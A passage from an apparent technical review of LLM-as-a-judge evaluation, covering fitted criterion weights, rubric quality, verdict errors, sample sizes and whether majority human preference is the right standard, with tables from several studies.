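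This method doesn't require a person or a model to state any priorities, unlike the pairwise method of Yang and colleagues. That may be an advantage, because people don't always describe their priorities accurately. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants whose decisions depended on very few features reported relatively more features as relevant.

### Priorities in the prompt or outside it

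*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) tested fitted weights for 87 attributes, such as verbosity, empathy and factual accuracy, using 21 LLM judges and 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. For each attribute, the judge saw the pair in both orders and picked the answer that had more of it. The verdict counted only if it was the same both times. Verbosity is neither good nor bad in itself, so the labels had to determine whether each attribute counted for or against an answer, and by how much.

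The researchers fitted separate weights for each judge and dataset on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. For four of the judges, they also tried using only the six attributes with the largest weights. In one method, they wrote the six into the prompt as a rubric and asked the judge for an overall verdict. In the other, they refitted the weights for those six and used the logistic model to predict the winner.

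| Judge | Direct verdict | Six attributes in the prompt | Six attributes, fitted weights | All 87, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% | 69.49% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% | 71.58% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% | 74.29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% | 72.04% |

Computing the total outside the model gained 1.8 to 2.8 points over the prompt for three of the judges and made no difference for Qwen3.5-27B.

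The rubric named the six attributes without saying how much each should count, so this comparison doesn't quite test telling a judge its priorities. The fitted model also had more information, because it combined up to six attribute comparisons per pair, each checked in both orders, while the prompted judge gave a single verdict. At T-Tech, a judge that gave an overall verdict after grading the criteria did better than a fixed rule, but nobody had fitted that rule to votes. Comparing fitted weights with a judge that has already graded the same criteria would be more informative.

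Prompting also didn't reliably give the judge the intended priorities. Cao and colleagues estimated which weights best explained each prompted judge's verdicts and compared them with the weights fitted to the labels. For Qwen3.5-27B, the similarity rose from 51% to 72%. For Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 59% to 54% even though accuracy improved. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge has adopted the priorities in its prompt just because its accuracy went up. (Similarity is an imperfect guide, since the six-attribute model itself scored only 57% for Qwen3.5-4B but was within a point of the full model's accuracy.)

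### Where the gains came from

Across all 21 judges and 17 datasets, fitted weights raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%. On the nine datasets that have human labels, gains ranged from 0.1 to 16.5 points, with an average of 4.7 and a median of 3.2.

The 16.5-point gain was on MT-Bench, where the judges' direct verdicts had unusually low agreement with the labels, averaging 62%. The best judge tested by Norman and colleagues reached 85% on MT-Bench without human ties. Fitted weights raised the average to 79%, so they may mainly have made up for poor direct verdicts.

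Much of Qwen3.5-4B's improvement has a similar explanation. On a dataset of summaries, its direct verdicts were right 33.7% of the time, worse than flipping a coin, probably because it often called a tie or gave a verdict the software couldn't read, either of which would count as an error. The fitted model nearly always picks a winner, and it was right 61.1% of the time. This dataset accounted for about two fifths of the judge's overall gain with all 87 attributes.

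Fitted weights can also make a judge less accurate. On JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness, Kimi-K3 chose the right answer 93.5% of the time when asked directly and 80.5% after reweighting. Working out the answer to a hard problem probably helps more than comparing responses on 87 qualities. A developer could add the direct verdict as an input to the logistic model, which Cao and colleagues didn't do.

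The same labels could also be used to train the judge itself through fine-tuning. Fitted weights beat fine-tuning for all four judges with 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning was better for three of them with all the training labels, typically about 2,100 per dataset.

### Comparing developers' weights with judges' weights

If researchers fit one set of weights to people's choices and another to a judge's, the difference suggests what the judge values too much or too little. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) built TRACE, a tool that does this for code. They collected about 500 developer votes in each of three settings: completing code in an editor, asking a chatbot for code, and requesting an edit.

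They drew up ten criteria per setting from GPT-4o's descriptions of how the answers differed and from engineers' comments. GPT-5.1 then decided which answer in each pair did better on each criterion. One logistic model used these scores to predict the developers' choices, and separate models used them to predict the verdicts of 13 LLM judges.

In code completion, judges tended to give more weight than developers to whether the code followed the expected logic and less to whether it was clear. GPT-5's weight on clarity was 0.50 lower than developers', so being clearer raised an answer's odds of winning about 1.65 times as much with developers as with GPT-5. In chat, judges gave too much credit for explanations of the code and too little for solutions suited to the particular problem. Judges were less consistent on edits, where DeepSeek-R1 gave clarity too little weight and Skywork Critic,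 a specialized judge, gave it too much.

When the researchers pooled the judges, they found significant gaps between the judges and the developers on eight of the 30 criteria. Comparing each judge separately with the developers, they found 35 significant gaps. These are less convincing, because 13 judges and 30 criteria make 390 comparisons, and about 20 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Every judge is also compared with the same set of developers' weights, so a chance error in one of those weights would look like a fault shared by all the judges.

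Mittal and colleagues also kept only the code completion votes in which the developer chose the second suggestion, to exclude people who had accepted the first without looking further. The resulting weights reflect the preferences of developers who passed over the first suggestion, and these developers may not be typical.

### Learning the criteria too

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, used preferences to write the criteria as well as to weight them. They started with HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and trained a bank of reusable criteria in three rounds:

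1. A language model looks at a pair, knowing which answer people preferred, and writes two to six criteria that the preferred answer meets better. Software merges near-duplicates.
2. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, compares the answers on the criteria.
3. The software fits a weight for each criterion, together with a selector, a small neural network that uses the words of a query to choose which criteria apply.
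4. The software removes weak and redundant criteria and picks out the pairs that the model still gets wrong or only narrowly right. A language model writes a plausible but worse answer for each of them, and the hard pairs then inspire new criteria for the next round.

The method takes its name from support vector machines, classifiers that depend mainly on the cases closest to the boundary between two groups. The total for a pair is

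F = Σ α_i w_i z_i

where w_i is the weight of criterion i, α_i is its relevance to the query, and z_i shows which answer did better on it. A positive total means that the first answer wins.

The finished bank had 1,024 criteria, and the judge used six per query. With these criteria, the judge was 82.8% accurate on RubricBench, which mixes preference pairs with tests of code, science and instruction-following. It was 83.1% accurate with human-written rubrics, 59.0% with criteria it wrote itself, and 55.2% when it gave verdicts directly. Although the learned and human-written criteria had almost the same accuracy, only one of the two was right on 27% of the pairs.

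With equal weights on the six selected criteria, accuracy fell by 18.5 points to 64.3%. This is far larger than the effect of weights in the studies without votes, but most of the loss probably occurred because some of the six criteria were not relevant. The selector usually picks only a few with confidence, and the software fills the remaining places with varied criteria. The top criterion alone gave 81.5%, so the gain seems to come from finding the one criterion that applies rather than from balancing several good ones. On three broader benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2%, hardly better than the 87.0% for direct verdicts.

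Of the bank's 159 criteria for code, 118 concern format, such as whether the code is in a properly marked block. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the training data, HelpSteer3, in which preferences often depended on presentation. The model that wrote the criteria may also have contributed, since it read the code without running it. In some test pairs, well-formatted but broken code beat less tidy code that worked.

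On RubricBench, however, code criteria made up only 32 of the selector's about 45,700 selections, so most of the code pairs must have been decided by criteria from other categories. One of the highly weighted science criteria is whether the answer gives the chance of hitting exactly two shots as 6p²(1 − p)². This is the solution to a single exercise, so the criterion is useless for almost any other query.

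### How many votes are enough?

The precision of a weight depends on how many votes come from pairs that differ on that criterion. Suppose 20 votes are on pairs that differ only in readability, and 12 favor the more readable answer. The fitted weight is 0.41, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.3, so readability could count for or against an answer. With 200 such votes and the same 60% preference, the interval narrows to between 0.1 and 0.7. If only a tenth of the pairs differ on readability, collecting those 200 votes requires 2,000 votes in total.

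With very few labels, a fitted weight can become infinite. This happens if, for example, only one answer includes a warning in five of the comparisons and that answer wins all five. Cao and colleagues used the standard remedy, a penalty on large weights that pulls uncertain ones toward zero. With 32 labels per dataset, two of the four judges in the fine-tuning comparison still did slightly worse with learned weights than with their direct verdicts. With 128 labels, all four did better. In a separate test of nine judges on three datasets, the gains leveled off after 128 to 256 labels.

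A few hundred votes can therefore produce a useful total, but not necessarily reliable individual weights. Cao and colleagues also fitted weights to the judges' own verdicts, separately for two halves of the data. For the full collection, the two sets of weights had a correlation of at least 0.84 for every judge tested. On JudgeBench, which has only 617 pairs, the correlation was about 0.2.

Criteria that usually occur together are hard to weight separately, even with large samples. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) estimated the effects of 24 features from 15,000 human comparisons. The estimates for some features were so strongly correlated that the paper reported only their combined effect. *AutoMetrics* (2025) handles overlap with partial least squares, a form of regression that first merges related measures into a few scores.

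A developer can also rule out absurd weights in advance. Sun and colleagues allow no negative weights, so a few odd votes can't teach the judge to reward an answer for leaving out a safety warning. The three main studies used very different amounts of data:

| Study | Preferences used for fitting | Weights | How the researchers checked the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 35,156 labels, typically about 2,100 per dataset | 87 per judge and dataset | 11,765 held-out pairs from the same datasets |
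| Mittal and colleagues | About 500 votes per setting | 10 per setting | Intervals from resampling the votes |
| Sun and colleagues | About 34,800 | 1,024, plus the selector | 5% of the data held out, then separate benchmarks |

### Do the weights transfer?

Weights learned on one dataset can transfer badly to another. Cao and colleagues found that the more verbose answer was preferred 79% of the time in the Nectar dataset but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. A judge that learned to reward length on Nectar would usually be wrong on PPE Best-of-K. Neither dataset has human labels, though. An AI supplied Nectar's preferences, and PPE Best-of-K's labels come from a benchmark.

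The three human datasets in *Feedback Forensics* (2025) differ less. Annotators favored verbose answers in all three, but about twice as strongly in one (0.34) as in another (0.16). They favored polite answers in two (0.14 and 0.15) but hardly at all in the third (0.01), which came from a public chatbot arena. A company that fits its weights to arena votes could therefore give politeness less weight than its own customers would.

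The features with the largest weights can also differ between datasets. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted linear weights to 50 features in each of two preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with an AI assistant, educational content had the largest positive weight. In SHP, which comes from Reddit, the feature with the largest positive weight was "conveying surprise".

How researchers choose the answers matters as much as who votes on them. In the RM-Bench pairs that Cao and colleagues used, the correct answer was always plain and the wrong one was elaborate. Fitted weights raised average accuracy from 65% to 94%, probably by learning to prefer the plainer answer, so they would fail if the styles were reversed.

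The bank from *Support Vector Rubrics* transferred well to other judges. It scored between 77% and 82% on RubricBench with four judges that were not used in its training. It transferred less well to safety questions, where HelpSteer3 has few examples. On RewardBench's safety pairs, GPT-OSS-120B was right 91.4% of the time without the bank and 82.8% with it. A team moving its judge into a new field should therefore collect some new votes from that field, even if the old weights worked well.

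### Testing on the votes that set the weights

Fitted weights match the votes they were fitted to better than they match new votes. Suppose a team fits 20 weights to 100 votes, using criteria unrelated to people's choices. The model will still match roughly 69% of those votes by fitting chance patterns. With 1,000 votes, the figure falls to about 56%. In both cases, the model would match 50% of new votes.

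A held-out test set guards against this, but the votes can influence the criteria as well as the weights. Cao and colleagues chose their six attributes using only the training labels, as they should. Sun and colleagues had even more reason to be careful, because the model that wrote their criteria was told which answer people had preferred. They removed training examples that shared long runs of text with the test benchmarks, 4.9% of the original data.

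*JudgeProfile* must contain repeated pairs, because it includes 4,000 items from MT-Bench, and six models answering MT-Bench's 80 two-part questions can produce at most 2,400 different comparisons. The paper's description of the split doesn't mention keeping repeats in the same set, so some comparisons may have been in both the training and test sets. If so, part of the 16.5-point gain on MT-Bench could come from testing the weights on pairs that helped to set them.

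## When a rubric-based judge disagrees with people, which part is at fault?

A judge that scores answers with a rubric can miss the majority label for four reasons. The rubric may leave out something people care about, or the judge may reach the wrong verdict on a criterion. The weights may not match how much each criterion matters to people, which usually lowers agreement by a few points. Finally, the votes may be so divided that another panel would have chosen the other answer, and changing the judge can't fix that.

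In the experiments that separate these causes, missing criteria account for the largest share of the disagreement, at least on hard pairs. Wrong verdicts matter more when outputs are long, criteria are subjective or two answers are nearly equal.

### Missing criteria

Changing only the rubric while keeping the same judge isolates the effect of missing criteria. *RubricBench* allows this for 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each query without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Most of the rubrics have four to six criteria.

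In the comparison of 100 pairs described earlier, switching to generated rubrics lowered the human annotators' score by 31 points (from 92% to 61%) and Gemini's by 29 (from 83% to 54%). Replacing the people with Gemini lowered the score by only 7 to 9 points. The criteria therefore account for roughly four fifths of the 38-point gap between the best and worst results, and a more careful judge would not have made up for the generated rubrics.

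With 100 pairs and two annotators, each figure has a margin of error between 5 and 10 points. The effect of the rubric is far larger than this margin, but the difference between Gemini and the people is much less certain. The annotators never compared the answers without a rubric, so the experiment can't show whether the generated criteria misled them or just failed to help.

The results are similar on the full set of pairs. Seven LLM judges scored 39% to 57% with no rubric, 47% to 60% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% with the human rubrics. Each judge scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric than with its own.

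These gaps are probably larger than a team would see on ordinary requests. The researchers kept a pair only if the request was complex, the worse answer looked better (for instance, because it was much longer), or LLM judges made reasoning errors about it. Several judges did worse than chance without a rubric, as expected on pairs selected to mislead them.

Generated rubrics can miss important criteria. In one query, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that points out the missing rate and asks for it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total beats one that asks. On safety questions, judges with generated rubrics were right only 25% to 39% of the time, compared with at least 89% with human rubrics. In the paper's safety example, the model should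 have refused the request, but the generated criteria check whether the answer did everything the user asked.

Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The method that recovered the most starts from broad criteria written by people. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. The paper calls these hallucinations, which seems too harsh, because a criterion broader than its human counterpart didn't count as a match. The paper also doesn't report how often two people's lists would match by the same strict standard.

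Generating more criteria didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

### From a wrong verdict to a wrong winner

A judge can misapply criteria even when they are the right ones. One *RubricBench* rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, then chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

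Wrong verdicts on individual criteria matter more when the two answers are close. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and answer A actually meets seven of them while answer B meets six. If the judge gets each verdict right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it prefers A in 60% of cases, calls a tie in 24% and prefers B in 16%. With half credit for ties, its accuracy is 72%. If it gets 95% of verdicts right, its accuracy rises to 81%.

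If A instead meets eight criteria and B five, the judge with 90% correct verdicts reaches 95%. The same judge may therefore be good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one and still be poor at choosing between two versions of one assistant. (The calculation ignores leniency that cancels out between the two answers.)

### How often are verdicts wrong?

To isolate wrong verdicts, researchers give the judge one output and one criterion and compare its decision with a reference label. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, a test of 2,458 such decisions. Some concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and the rest concern full records of a coding agent's work on a task, which average 49,400.

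A hired team and an internal group independently labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4% of the items (kappa 0.808), and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on criteria the output met and its accuracy on criteria the output missed, so a judge that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
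|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges did about as well as the people. The comparison slightly favors the people, because whenever both groups agreed, their answer became the final label, even if it was wrong. But the researchers had removed subjective and ambiguous criteria, so a typical rubric would be harder to apply.

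The judges erred mainly by passing outputs that met only part of a criterion or by adding demands that the criterion didn't contain, such as particular wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made mostly different errors, with an average overlap between any two judges of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. Many errors therefore come from the particular judge rather than the difficulty of the criterion, and a second model could catch some of them.

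### A harder test with less certain labels

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested verdicts on ordinary chat answers, using 3,486 decisions that LLMs had labelled. Four judges first assessed each answer against its whole checklist, and the researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then assessed the remaining criteria one at a time. Where they now agreed, their shared verdict became the label, and these 2,034 cases formed the easy set. Where they still disagreed, two further models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons. The 1,452 cases on which those two agreed formed the hard set.

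| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | not reported | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not reported | 83.0% |
| o3 | not reported | 84.8% |

The figures are again balanced accuracy. On the hard set, the selection of cases affects the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four judges whose disagreement defined that set. At most three of the four can be right on a case where they disagree, so their average accuracy can't be much above 75%. By contrast, o3 has an advantage because it helped set the labels. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had no part in the labelling, so the differences among them are more informative.

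Two people checked 160 of the labels and agreed with 85.0% of them. Some labels must therefore be wrong or debatable, so little can be concluded from the difference between 83.0% and 84.8%.

### Batching and voting

Putting several criteria into one call saves money but can make the verdicts worse. Pan and colleagues found that when judges gave reasons before their verdicts, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.9% with the whole checklist in one call and 77.4% with one criterion per call. GPT-4.1 rose from 70.4% to 82.2%, but its gain is probably inflated because it was also one of the four labelling judges. The researchers kept only the criteria on which those judges disagreed when they saw the whole checklist, and based the easy labels on verdicts given one at a time. Qwen2.5-32B wasn't involved in the labelling, so its 7.5-point gain is a better guide. Asking for reasons first added 7 to 9 points, whether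 or not the criteria shared a call.

The effect of batching also depends on the length of the output. On research reports, Peng and colleagues found small and mixed effects. On coding records, all six judges they tested did worse with four or five criteria in a call, often by more than ten points. The exact losses are uncertain because this experiment used a fifth of the data, which probably included only about 29 coding criteria that the agent had failed. Changing the verdict on one of those would move the score by nearly two points. The consistent decline across all six judges is therefore stronger evidence than the size of any one loss.

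Running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict also helped, mostly on coding, but nearly all of the gain came within three to five votes. More votes only average out random variation, so they don't correct a judge that consistently misreads a criterion.

A majority vote among different judges can be unreliable when they disagree. In a preliminary test against human labels, Pan and colleagues found that their four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they agreed. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, less often than o3 alone (79.9%). Developers should therefore send divided cases to a person or a stronger model.

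### Do judges agree more on important criteria?

Errors on heavily weighted criteria do the most harm, so it would be reassuring if judges were especially reliable on them. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on ResearcherBench's expert-weighted criteria:

| Weight | Verdicts compared | Kappa between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 0.477 |
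| 2 (supporting point) | 1,422 | 0.566 |
| 3 (core finding) | 381 | 0.532 |

Agreement was lowest on the least important criteria, but it didn't rise steadily with importance. The difference in agreement between the core findings and the nice-to-have points is small enough to be chance. Agreement rose with weight on OpenAI's reports but fell on Gemini's.

These figures also measure only agreement between two models, which could both make the same mistake. Gemini 3 Flash was the more lenient judge in three quarters of the 600 disagreements, but without human labels for these verdicts, nobody can tell which judge was right. A team should therefore check verdicts on the heavily weighted criteria against human labels.

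The type of criterion seemed to matter more than its weight. The judges disagreed on 28% of verdicts about critical analysis, such as whether a report assessed a method's limitations, but on about 15% of verdicts about depth or about listing items.

### Wording

Some wrong verdicts come from how a criterion is written. Rao and Callison-Burch also had Gemini 3 Flash grade students' chemistry answers against 27 criteria that human graders had already applied. On one criterion, which gave credit for *partially* explaining a relationship, the judge matched the graders on only 5 of 32 answers.

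The likely reason is that another criterion gave twice as many points for explaining the relationship fully. The graders seem to have treated the two as alternatives and marked only one. The judge saw each criterion in a separate call, so it could easily count a full explanation as a partial one too. Adding "but not fully" to the criterion for a partial explanation might fix most of these errors. Each criterion has to make sense by itself if the judge is going to see it in a separate call.

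Negative wording can also lead a judge to record the wrong verdict. Under one of the HealthBench criteria that Han and Kim used, an answer should fail if it contains a follow-up question to the user. In a trial run, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer should fail because it contained such questions, then recorded the criterion as met.

Unclear wording can make judges disagree. When Han and Kim had disputed clauses rewritten in *Agreement Without Alignment*, described earlier, the judges moved closer to one another on one dataset but no closer to people. Han and Kim had fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, in their own records rather than a public registry. As a control, Claude Opus 5.5, the model that rewrote the disputed clauses, also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

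On SummEval, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for several raters. It was 0.572 after the control edits, so targeting the disputed clauses made a difference. The rank correlation between the judges' average scores and the experts' ratings was 0.501 with the original rubric, 0.494 with the rewritten one and 0.516 in the control. On all three datasets, the judges were slightly closer to people after the control edits than after the targeted ones, although each difference could be chance.

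Han and Kim's explanation is that when a clause has two possible readings, a model that rewrites it without human labels has no information about which one the annotators used. The rewrite can lead all the judges to the same reading, but that reading may be wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what each clause should mean.

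### Judges that share the same error

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* shows how far agreement among judges can differ from agreement with people. The table adds the judges' agreement with one another to the comparison described earlier, which covered 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The first three columns of figures give the average correlation between two raters:

| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Last figure as a share of human agreement |
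|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the two subjective rubrics, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, so a team that checked only the agreement between judges would have seen nothing wrong.

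Averaging several judges helps only up to a point, because it removes the errors that differ between judges but not the ones they share. The researchers compared a panel of five judges, and separately a third person, with the average rating of two other people. Converted from the angles they report, the panel's correlation on task quality was about 0.63, higher than the third person's 0.55. The panel did worse than the person on the two subjective rubrics, with about 0.38 against 0.43 for linguistic acceptability and 0.41 against 0.44 for hallucinations. The paper estimates that even an unlimited number of similar judges would stay below the human level on both, though this is an extrapolation from five judges and the gap on hallucinations is small.

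The contrast between verifiable and subjective rubrics rests on only one verifiable rubric, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

### Overall verdicts that the criteria don't explain

Some judges grade each criterion and then give an overall verdict that may have little to do with those grades. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested for this on Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult user questions. Four older judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same response. The researchers used regression to measure how well the five scores predicted the overall verdict, allowing for nonlinear effects and for criteria that mattered more in combination.

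On average, about 55% of the variance in the overall verdicts remained unexplained. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and between 52% and 61% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% when the model reasoned first and up to 90.5% when it didn't.

This means that a developer can't tell from the rubric what such a judge bases its verdicts on, but it doesn't mean that 55% of the verdicts were wrong. The judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion mattered in the domain, so the right weights could vary by question, but the regression used the same weights throughout. The software also recorded "no preference" when it couldn't parse a verdict, which would weaken any relationship between grades and verdicts. And an overall verdict that departs from the grades can be the better one, as at T-Tech.

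The five criteria also gave much less separate information than their names suggest. For most pairs, the rank correlation was above 0.93, so an answer's style score was nearly interchangeable with its correctness score. If a team finds correlations this high in its own data, its judge effectively has only one criterion.

### Finding the fault

A team whose judge falls short can narrow down the cause with a modest amount of labelling:

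1. **Check the votes.** Estimate the ceiling from the annotators' disagreement, and see how often a left-out annotator matches the majority of the others. If the judge already does as well as that person, changes to the rubric may have little left to gain.
2. **Have people apply the rubric.** Draw about 100 pairs at random and ask people who didn't vote on them to decide whether each answer meets each criterion. Add up their verdicts with the current weights, and compare the winners with the majority labels.
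3. **Compare the two totals.** Suppose the judge's totals match the majority on 66% of pairs, the totals from human verdicts match on 70%, and the ceiling is at least 85%. Matching the human verdicts would then gain about 4 points, and the other 15 or more must come from the criteria or the weights.
4. **Separate missing criteria from wrong weights.** Look at the pairs that the human verdicts still get wrong. If the answer people preferred meets no criterion that the other answer misses, no set of positive weights can make it win, so the rubric lacks something. Ask the voters why they chose it. If the preferred answer does meet such a criterion, different weights might be enough.
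5. **Sort the wrong verdicts by criterion.** If they cluster on a few criteria, compare the judge's reasons with the people's and rewrite the wording to match what the people meant. If they are spread out, try one criterion per call, reasons before verdicts, three to five votes, or another model.
6. **Test the repaired judge on new pairs**, not on the ones that revealed the fault.

Applying the rubric by hand is the slow part. The RuVerBench labels took about six minutes each, and at that pace 100 pairs of answers with ten criteria would take 200 hours. Chat answers should take less time to label because they are much shorter than research reports or coding records. A team can save time by having people check only the criteria on which the judge gave the two answers different verdicts, plus a small sample of the others to catch differences the judge missed.

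## Is majority preference the right standard?

The checks described so far measure how well a judge matches the majority label, but they don't show whether a team should want it to. A majority vote can hide real differences of opinion, and the majority can prefer a wrong answer. Giving annotators a rubric makes them agree more, but their votes may then no longer show what people prefer.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

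Suppose 70 of 100 people choose answer A and 30 choose answer B. The 70 may find only A acceptable, and the 30 only B. Or all 100 may find both answers acceptable, and 70 pick A because it is slightly shorter. The votes are the same in both cases, but a developer who ships B gives 70 people an answer they find unacceptable only in the first case.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" to describe items that could reasonably receive more than one rating. Most validation studies force annotators to choose a single rating for such items. The alternative is to let them mark every rating they find reasonable, which gives a response set. Annotators could then answer a yes-or-no question with yes, no, or both.

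Using the majority label can lead to the opposite decision from counting everyone who finds a rating reasonable. Suppose 30% of annotators call a comment toxic and 70% don't, so the majority label is "not toxic". If three in ten of those who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", then 51% of all annotators find "toxic" a reasonable rating. A website that removes comments when at least half of annotators find "toxic" reasonable should remove this one, but it would keep the comment if it used the majority label.

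LLM judges also settle such cases in different ways. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, collected both single choices and response sets from eight models. When a judge chose "no" on whether a summary was fluent, it would also have accepted "yes" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. A judge can therefore lose points for choosing a different rating from people, even if it accepts exactly the same ratings as they do.

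To see whether this changes which judge a team would select, the researchers picked the judge that best matched people's single choices. They then tested it on deciding which outputs to block and on estimating what share of outputs have a certain quality. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models in the final version, judges selected this way did up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets.

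Guerdan and colleagues describe such changes in ranking as common, but they don't always happen. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa also gave the least biased estimate. On fluency, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one measure of agreement, even though its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 points more.

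The 31% is a maximum that depends on how often people who chose one rating would also have accepted another. The datasets contained only people's single choices, so the researchers had to assume this rate, and they tried a range of values. For toxicity, they deliberately sampled disputed comments. None of the 11 tasks asked people which of two answers they preferred, so the effect on preference judges could be larger or smaller.

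### A single decision doesn't require a winner for every pair

A company choosing between two systems needs one answer for the whole comparison, however divided its users are, but majority labels give a separate answer for each pair of responses. Suppose a company compares systems X and Y on 100 queries. On 60 of them, people prefer X by 55% to 45%, and on the other 40 they prefer Y by 90% to 10%. X wins 60 of the 100 majority labels, but Y gets 63% of all the votes. A company that wants to please the most users should probably choose Y.

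A company may not need to choose one response style for everyone. If beginners prefer long explanations and specialists prefer short ones, it can offer both as a setting. A majority label from a mixed panel would mostly depend on how many of each group took part.

Researchers can also test how well a judge predicts the split in people's preferences. They have the judge estimate the probability that a person will prefer A, count each vote as 1 for A or 0 for B, and average the squared differences between the estimates and the votes. If 55% of people prefer A, an estimate of 55% has an expected error of about 0.25 and an estimate of 100% has an expected error of 0.45, although both would be marked correct against the majority label. The expected error is lowest when the estimate equals the true share. The method works even with one vote per pair, as long as there are many pairs.

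Better instructions can remove some of the indeterminacy before anyone votes. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined tie option to comparisons, so that people who find two answers equally good don't have to pick one. A team that already has forced choices can collect response sets for a small sample and use them to adjust the rest. In the experiments, one or two hundred such ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets. Whoever will act on the result still has to decide, as a matter of policy, how many people must find a rating reasonable before it counts.

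### When people prefer a wrong answer

A vote can also be nearly unanimous and wrong. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue that crowd workers are unreliable on hard questions because they lack the time or knowledge to check a proof or a program, and may choose the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. They propose that judges apply three standards in order: whether the answer follows the instructions, whether it is correct, and only then whether people like its style. If the question asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't answer the question, and "Madrid" should beat "Barcelona" however well either is written.

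This is why the JudgeBench labels in the experiments above record correctness. Tan and colleagues started with difficult questions that have known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and they kept the questions it answered both correctly and incorrectly. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so their style is similar and does little to help the judge choose between them.

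Judges saw each of the 350 pairs in both orders and generally had to choose correctly both times to get credit. The paper treats 50% as random guessing, but a judge that flipped a coin for each order would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 56.6% and o3-mini 80.9%. These models are old now, and Kimi-K3 did much better in the later test by Cao and colleagues.

Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the problems themselves:

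| Model | Solved the problem | Picked the right answer as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The models' average accuracies at solving problems and judging answers are close, but the two can differ a lot within a subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly. Similar averages also don't show that judges misjudge answers to the same questions they can't solve.

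### Judging questions the judge can't answer

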